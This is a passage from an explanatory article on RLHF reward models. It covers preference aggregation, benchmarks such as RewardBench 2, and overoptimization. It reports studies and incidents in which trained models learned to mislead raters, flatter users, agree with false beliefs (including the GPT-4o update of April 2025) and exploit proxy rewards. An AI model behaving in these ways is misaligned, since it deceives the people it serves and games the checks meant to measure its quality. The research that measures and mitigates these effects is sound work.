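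Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Arena votes, but gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. With these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

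Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that many developers shorten their inputs, and that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer either. This fairly describes some labelling work, but their original paper did not mention these limits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training rewards persuasion when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens when they can.

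### Agreement with the user

A rater may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Suppose the user writes, "I think water boils at 100 °C at 3,000 metres. Is that right?" A sycophantic answer would be "yes", which repeats D's mistake but pleases the user.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

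To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted

P(first answer preferred) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

where φᵢ is 1 if the first answer has more of feature i, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score built from named features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

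Newer evidence narrows the claim further. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right.

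The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether raters reward flattery therefore depends on who they are, what they are judging and what the developer asks of them.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

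As with length, training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens, starting from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights an answer that scores r by e^(r/β).

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the starting policy's probability of agreeing with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

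p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / ( p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀ )

Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which makes m₁ about 7.4 times as large as m₀ when β is 0.1. Training would raise the rate at which a policy agrees with the false belief from 20% to 65%, but a policy that started at 0.1% would stay below 1%. A policy that already corrects users reliably is therefore largely protected from the raters' bias.

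When training pressure is weak, only the average scores of the two kinds of answer matter. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement has the higher average score exactly when the average of

log( P / (1 − P) )

is positive, where P is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Winning most comparisons is not enough. If agreement wins 55% of the time against nine corrections in ten but only 5% of the time against an especially clear tenth, the average is −0.11, and training reduces sycophancy. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few very appealing examples of agreement can reverse the result.

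Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from an ordinary policy and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Developers who label a dataset with a reward model select the chosen answer in the same way, so sampling more answers per prompt would make the chosen answers more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less so on the second.

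Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing such agreement is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example it is 0.2, equal to the gap the raters introduced. The policy would still agree with the false belief 20% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty.

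They also conjecture that raters who write their own prompts will favour agreement more, because these raters may share the mistake in the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows the risk of learning directly from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

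OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

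Some invented numbers show how a shift in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 above agreement, and the user signal scores agreement 1 above a correction. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the user signal, the correction leads by 0.2. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.1, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users and release the update. Its user trials measure success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please the people who give those ratings.

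OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The changes also involved memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates their effects. The case is weaker evidence about paid raters, because they often judge a stranger's conversation, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up is usually the person whose opinion the reply supports.

### When 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B

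In some disagreements, neither side is mistaken. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A because it is concise, and 40% prefer answer B because it is detailed. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

This gap shows which answer the majority preferred and how large the majority was, but not whether the raters form two groups. It would be the same whether 60% of raters always chose A and the rest always chose B, or every rater chose A six times out of ten. In both cases, two raters would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The developer could tell the cases apart only by asking the same people again. Raters with fixed tastes would repeat their choice every time, while wavering raters would repeat it 52% of the time. If there are two groups, the developer can serve both by letting users choose between short and detailed answers.

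Reinforcement learning then nearly eliminates the minority's answer. With β at 0.1, the reward gap multiplies the odds of A against B by about 58, so a policy that began by writing each equally often would write A 98% of the time. When the reward model is used to label a dataset, it marks A as chosen in every comparison, whereas individual human labels would mark B as chosen in 40% of them.

The score also leaves out how strongly each side prefers its answer. Suppose the raters who prefer A would hardly mind reading B, while those who prefer B are students who cannot follow A. Giving everyone B might then do more good overall, even though the labels would still favour A.

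### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) is about hidden context, which affects raters' choices but does not appear in the dataset. Examples include a rater's tastes, knowledge and purpose. Because this context is missing from the data, a reward model has to average over it, which can produce a ranking that the majority would reject.

Suppose the developer adds answer E, a longer and less organized version of B. The 60% who like brevity rank the answers A, B, E. The 40% who like detail rank them B, E, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

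| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| E | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to every other answer, but B has the highest average because it always beats E. Ranking the answers by this average gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

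When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model produces the same order. At the lowest loss, the gradient for each answer's score is zero, which means that

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ σ( rᵢ − rⱼ )

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of raters who prefer answer i to answer j, and the sums cover all the other answers. The right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the answer that wins most often on average must have the highest score. In this example, the best scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for E. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

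*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a population in which three voters rank the options as our first group does and two as our second does. Simulated RLHF gave the option corresponding to B a probability close to 1, although a majority preferred the one corresponding to A.

The reward model's ranking depends on which answers the developer sampled. With only A and B, it would rank A first. Adding E, which no rater ranks first, makes it rank B first. Changing which models write the answers can therefore change the order of two answers even if no rater's opinion of them has changed.

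A reward model can keep some of the lost information by predicting a range of scores for each answer. The range for A would be wide, because 60% of raters rank it first and 40% rank it last. The developer would then see that raters are divided over A, but would still have to decide which answer the policy should give.

### A majority cycle

In the last example, one answer beat each of the others by majority, and a different way of counting could have found it. Sometimes no such answer exists. Let F be the answer "About 90 °C, so boil your pasta a few minutes longer", and suppose the raters fall into three equal groups.

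| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want only the physics | A | B | F |
| Students who want a full explanation | B | F | A |
| Cooks | F | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to F, and two prefer F to A. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above F, and F above A. This is impossible because

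( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(F) ) + ( r(F) − r(A) ) = 0

and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero. The lowest loss comes from giving all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority. In practice, small accidents of sampling would put one answer slightly ahead, and reinforcement learning would favour it as if raters had preferred it. A pairwise preference model can represent the cycle, but it doesn't determine which answer to give.

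### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery resolves such cases by assigning each answer a probability instead of picking one. Let M(y, y′) be the share of raters who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, defines a maximal lottery as a set of probabilities p for which

Σ p(y) · q(y′) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0

for every other set of probabilities q, where the sum covers all pairs of answers. In other words, no other way of choosing answers would beat the lottery on average.

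In the cycle, the maximal lottery gives A, B and F a probability of one third each. Against any one of them, it ties a third of the time, loses by a majority a third of the time and wins by an equally large majority a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave F. If the majorities differ in size, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

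When one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. It would choose A in the example with E, and the simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also settled on the majority's option. Maximal lotteries stop an extra candidate from overturning a majority and deal fairly with cycles, but they do not give each group its own answer. In the simple 60–40 case, the lottery would choose A every time, so the minority would do no better than under a single score.

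Lotteries are also harder to use. For a short list of candidate answers, a computer can find the probabilities with linear programming, a standard optimization method. A language model can write far too many different answers for that, so a developer has to train the model towards the lottery using pairwise comparisons. The simulation used invented populations, so it does not show how common cycles are among real raters.

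### When one score is enough

A developer could reasonably argue that a single score takes little compute, is easy to use in training and is adequate for most prompts. If raters broadly agree on how to rank the answers and differ mainly because of random mistakes, the Bradley-Terry model recovers the shared ranking, and a more complicated method would add little.

The evidence for this reply is indirect but substantial. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores reflected six of their ten types of error, and the other four occurred in less than 1% of answers. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on ordinary Arena votes raised accuracy by 23 points once it was given the story. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the public reward models favoured answers that corrected the user.

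These results support using a single score to measure general quality, but that score may still have serious faults on particular kinds of prompt. In the same study by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors had little weight in the overall score. The rerun measured only whether answers were correct, so it can't show what happens when two groups of users want different things.

A developer can look for such faults before adopting a more complicated method. Several people should label the same sample of pairs, repeating some pairs, and the dataset should record which rater made each choice. If specialists consistently disagree with the majority, the developer needs better-informed labels. If the disagreement matches differences in users' tastes, adding the user's preference to the prompt lets one reward model score answer A higher for some users and answer B higher for others. These checks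 aren't possible with a dataset that has only one label for most pairs, like InstructGPT's.

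## Does a higher score mean a better answer?

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which they collect with the training data but do not train on. The model scores both answers in each pair, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer people preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. High accuracy means the model orders answers much as the raters did, but that may not be enough for training a policy or labelling a dataset.

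### Why accuracy stops short of 100%

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a perfect reward model scores A higher and still matches only 60% of the individual labels on that pair. Across a whole test set, the highest accuracy a model can expect is the average share of raters who side with the majority. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors implied that each picked the right answer about 84% of the time, so a perfect model would match about 84% of their labels. A model that matches 75% is therefore about 9 points below the ceiling.

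Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an example of a much lower ceiling. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In one version of their experiment, they drew each label at random, using the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the large model's scores. These labels favored the lower-scoring answer in 33.6% of 300,000 pairs. The large model itself would therefore be only 66.4% accurate on them, although its scores define the truth in this experiment.

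Developers can raise the highest accuracy a model can reach on a test by using only pairs that people agree about. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a text-and-image test, keeps pairs on which experts strongly agree. People get more than 90% of them right, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro get between 66% and 75%, so rater disagreement cannot explain most of the models' errors. But such a test leaves out close calls like A against B, which are common when all the answers come from one good policy.

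Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. Ranking the padded answer B above A lowers a reward model's accuracy as much as ranking the false answer D above A.

### RewardBench 2 and what its scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench test. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest, so guessing gives 25%. A model that got each comparison right 90% of the time would pick the right answer on about 73% of prompts if its mistakes were independent (0.9³). This helps explain why models score about 20 points lower than on the original test.

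About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. The table shows how they decided which answers were right. It also shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge and of the best reward model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the right answer | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
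|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which answers are accurate | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
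| Ties | 102 | Handmade questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The average gives each domain equal weight, so the 102 prompts in the Ties domain count as much as the 495 in Focus. The results are from 2025 and are not a current ranking. Comparing them with later scores requires care because researchers adapt the test. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 other prompts for development, so its averages are not comparable with those in the table.

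The Ties domain tests how far apart the scores are as well as their order. For the boiling-point prompt, "90 °C" and "194 °F" are equally right. A good reward model should score both above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the two right ones. Otherwise reinforcement learning would push the policy harder towards one unit of temperature than towards a correct answer.

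Malik and colleagues then tested whether a higher benchmark score leads to better results in use. They began with best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They had an early version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and let 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores in the benchmark's factuality domain predicted the results best.

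This is encouraging for developers who label datasets, because they also take the highest-scoring of several answers. Lambert, who worked on the benchmark, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production* that its scores can help developers choose a model for data filtering. But developers labeling datasets also need a rejected answer that provides a useful contrast, and the experiment measured only the quality of the chosen answer.

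Benchmark scores were much less closely related to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO using 17 reward models. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same preference data had brought it to 60.3. A very low benchmark score was a rough sign that training would go poorly. But reward models that suited the policy and scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the one trained with DPO.

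A high score often did not help when the reward model and the policy started from different models. Reward models that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu policy, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. The policy also did worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained with those models.

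### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

Leaving out the KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights in the direction

E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄ ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

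where r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers to the prompt. If the policy's usual answers all score about the same, every term is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance, E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄ )² ], taken over the answers the policy writes. Suppose the policy writes A, B, C and D equally often. A reward model that scores them 2, 1, −1 and −2 has a variance of 2.5. One that scores them 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 has the same perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.025. A developer could remove this difference by multiplying the second set of scores by ten, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have a low variance on that scale if it uses most of its range on text that the policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish.

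They prove that the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

whatever the reward model's accuracy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, so they also ran experiments.

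The researchers treated scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward and used them to label training data for five new reward models. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had on-policy answers, which a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model generated. The other prompts had answers from UltraFeedback. The researchers made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

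| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, even ArmoRM's own scores worked less well than those of a model trained to imitate them. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures cover only the five trained models and the squeezed one, which was made to be accurate and slow, so they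 do not show that accuracy does harm. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that when training with an imperfect model went on long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

In the last two columns of the table, the model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate of the five on such answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A benchmark made of other models' answers would have ranked it first, which could mislead anyone using that benchmark to choose a reward model.

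High variance alone does not ensure better answers. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. True quality did not rise as much because this reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model differed between policies, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding about shared origins, although they did not measure variance.

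This problem affects dataset labelling less. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, which depends only on how the model ranks the answers. A preference pair also records only which answer ranked higher, so narrow score gaps cause harm mainly when a developer discards pairs below a minimum gap.

### How true quality rises and then falls

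A reward model whose scores vary widely can train a language model quickly but toward the wrong goal. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reward-model training, this effect is called overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. They would have needed far too many labels from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as chosen. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each of these "proxy" models and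 checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score went on climbing. The researchers expressed the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

- best-of-N selection: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-N selection, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d.

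Best-of-N selection has a known KL cost, which follows from ranks. Let F be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Keeping the best of N multiplies that answer's probability by N · F^(N − 1), as long as ties are rare. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, and log F averages −1/N among them. Therefore

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

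The KL divergence is 1.2 when the best of 8 answers is chosen, 4.3 for 200 and 10 for 60,000. It grows so slowly that sampling rarely takes a policy far from where it started. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, quality would peak at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The whole gain would be lost at a divergence of 25, or some 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

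Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell less steeply. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not change it. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

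Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants mainly to two kinds of error. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random noise, some answers are selected because their noise happened to be high, so quality rises more slowly than the score. But this kind of error should never make quality fall. They think quality falls mostly because optimization leads the policy to produce text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep rewarding longer answers well past the point where length helps.

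The experiment used no human raters after the gold model was trained, so it did not measure the gap between what raters choose and what they want. The proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, which may have helped them imitate it unusually well.

### Later measurements

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts for DPO and similar methods, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

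Lambert describes the same pattern in practice in *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book. Training seems to be going well because the reward keeps rising, but scores on outside tests peak and then fall.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In a simplified model where true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

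gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving the policy further can't bring a larger gain, because the data doesn't contain enough information to guide it. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the data limit by only about 11%.

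Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose the N that gave the highest gold score, up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. They selected or reweighted stored answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

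### How labelling a dataset selects errors

A developer who uses a reward model to label a preference dataset also optimizes against that model. The developer keeps the highest- and lowest-scored of several answers, and extreme scores tend to contain large errors.

Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.4 above the average and the lowest about 1.4 below it. If these two answers form a preference pair, their score gap is about 2.8, and the label records only error. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn that gap into a 94% probability that people prefer the chosen answer. A filter that discards pairs with a gap below 1 would remove only about 3 in 1,000 of these pairs.

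Real differences in quality change the picture. Gao and colleagues give the share of a score difference that is real when both quality and error follow a bell curve:

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If the true quality of the eight answers has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the error, then on average half of any gap in score reflects a real difference in quality. If the standard deviation of true quality is 0.5, only a fifth does. The table applies this to the best and worst of N answers, keeping the standard deviation of the error at 1.

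| Standard deviation of quality | N | Average score gap | Average real gap | Pairs whose label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | No right label |
| 0 | 8 | 2.8 | 0 | No right label |
| 0 | 64 | 4.7 | 0 | No right label |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 1 | 64 | 6.6 | 3.3 | Under 1% |

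A larger N gives fewer wrong labels when the answers really differ in quality, because the quality gap widens along with the score gap. If the answers are equally good, only the score gap widens, which makes errors look more convincing.

Measured accuracies suggest that the table's rows for quality standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 are realistic. With two answers, the table's reward model is right 65% of the time in the 0.5 row and 75% of the time in the 1 row. Razin and colleagues' model with 75% on-policy training data reached 65.6% on the policy's own answers and 73.2% on UltraFeedback's more varied ones. On this rough comparison, about four fifths of a typical score gap between the policy's own answers was error. Larger reward models should do better, but picking the better answer also gets harder as training removes a policy's worst answers and leaves ones that are more alike.

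The calculation favours large N by assuming that extreme errors are as rare as a bell curve implies. Suppose instead that one answer in 100 has a quirk that the reward model overrates so much that the answer always wins. With two answers per prompt, the chosen answer has the quirk in 2% of pairs. That rises to 8% with eight answers, 47% with 64 and 87% with 200. Independent errors partly cancel when a policy trains on many pairs, but these errors don't, because they all favour the same quirk. This could partly explain why Xiao and colleagues got worse results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as they sampled more answers, though they did not test it. The advice of Pukdee and colleagues on choosing N doesn't cover this risk, because their analysis assumes that the labeller always identifies the better answer.

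### Stronger KL penalties

A larger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, adding a penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, only the proxy score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training would have done. They warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

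The penalty is therefore a useful limit if the developer knows where to set it. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the rule does not give a figure for a particular model. In dataset labelling, choosing from fewer answers (a smaller N) is the equivalent of a stronger penalty. Choosing the best of five answers instead of the best of 200 lowers the KL divergence from 4.3 to 0.8.

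### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer averages or reduces to the lowest one. Taking the lowest is more cautious, since an answer then scores well only if every model rates it highly. Averaging the scores of four models with independent errors would halve the standard deviation of the error, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores of eight equally good answers would shrink from 2.8 to 1.4.

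Reward models rarely make independent errors, because they often learn from the same data. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the gap shrinks only to 2.4, and even an unlimited number of models could not bring it below 2.2. If all four models overrate padding, both their average score and their lowest score for a padded answer will be too high.

Published results fit this expectation. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, though according to the title of the earlier one, they do not eliminate it. Razin and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that ensembles help because several models together are less likely to score all of a policy's answers alike.

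### Fresh labels on new answers

New human comparisons of the current policy's answers address the cause of the fall more directly, since they bring the reward model's training data back in line with what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by

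β · d · log k

With β at 0.2, d at 5 and four rounds, that is about 1.4. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The calculation can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It also leaves the loss from random noise unchanged.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues provides more direct support. Replacing UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from the policy raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. They did this only once, before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment shows that matching the data to the policy helps, but not whether repeating the process does. However, the model trained only on the policy's answers was the least accurate on other answers. The model trained with 75% of its pairs from the policy kept most of both advantages.

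The choice of answers that people compare matters as much as the number. Zhao and Jun send raters the pairs for which the reward model is least certain which answer is better. This reduces the number of labels needed if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. But overoptimization produces answers that the model confidently overrates, and their method would miss these. To catch them, a developer should also ask people to compare a sample of the highest-scoring answers with answers that scored near the average. If people prefer the highest-scoring answers no more than half the time, the reward model's top scores no longer identify better answers.

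### Stopping early, with people as the judges

The proxy's score doesn't show when quality has peaked, so developers need another way to decide when to stop training. Malik and colleagues tested several stages of each PPO run and reported the best one, which amounts to early stopping based on outside tests. For qualities that such tests don't cover, a developer can save the policy at intervals and ask people to compare each version's answers with the previous version's, without telling them which is which.

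These checks need few labels compared with training a reward model. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, which is usually enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. Ten checks need 4,000 labels, or about $2,000 at the $0.50 per human label that Liu and colleagues assume. The checks will miss small declines between neighbouring versions, so raters should also compare each version with the starting policy and the best version so far.

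Early stopping is only as reliable as the judges who decide when to stop. Raters with three minutes per answer, like those in the study by Wen and colleagues, may keep approving a policy that has become more persuasive but no more accurate. A model judge that helped label the training data is even worse, because the policy has already learned to produce answers it rates highly. The people who decide when to stop need more time and better tools than those who labelled the pairs, and a developer can afford to provide them because there are only a few thousand comparisons to make.

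## Checking correctness separately from preference

A reward model's single score has to reflect both whether an answer is true and whether people like how it is written. For many prompts, developers can test correctness by another method and use the reward model only to choose among the correct answers.

### Comparing an answer with a key

The simplest checkable reward compares the answer with a known one:

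r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) = a, and 0 otherwise

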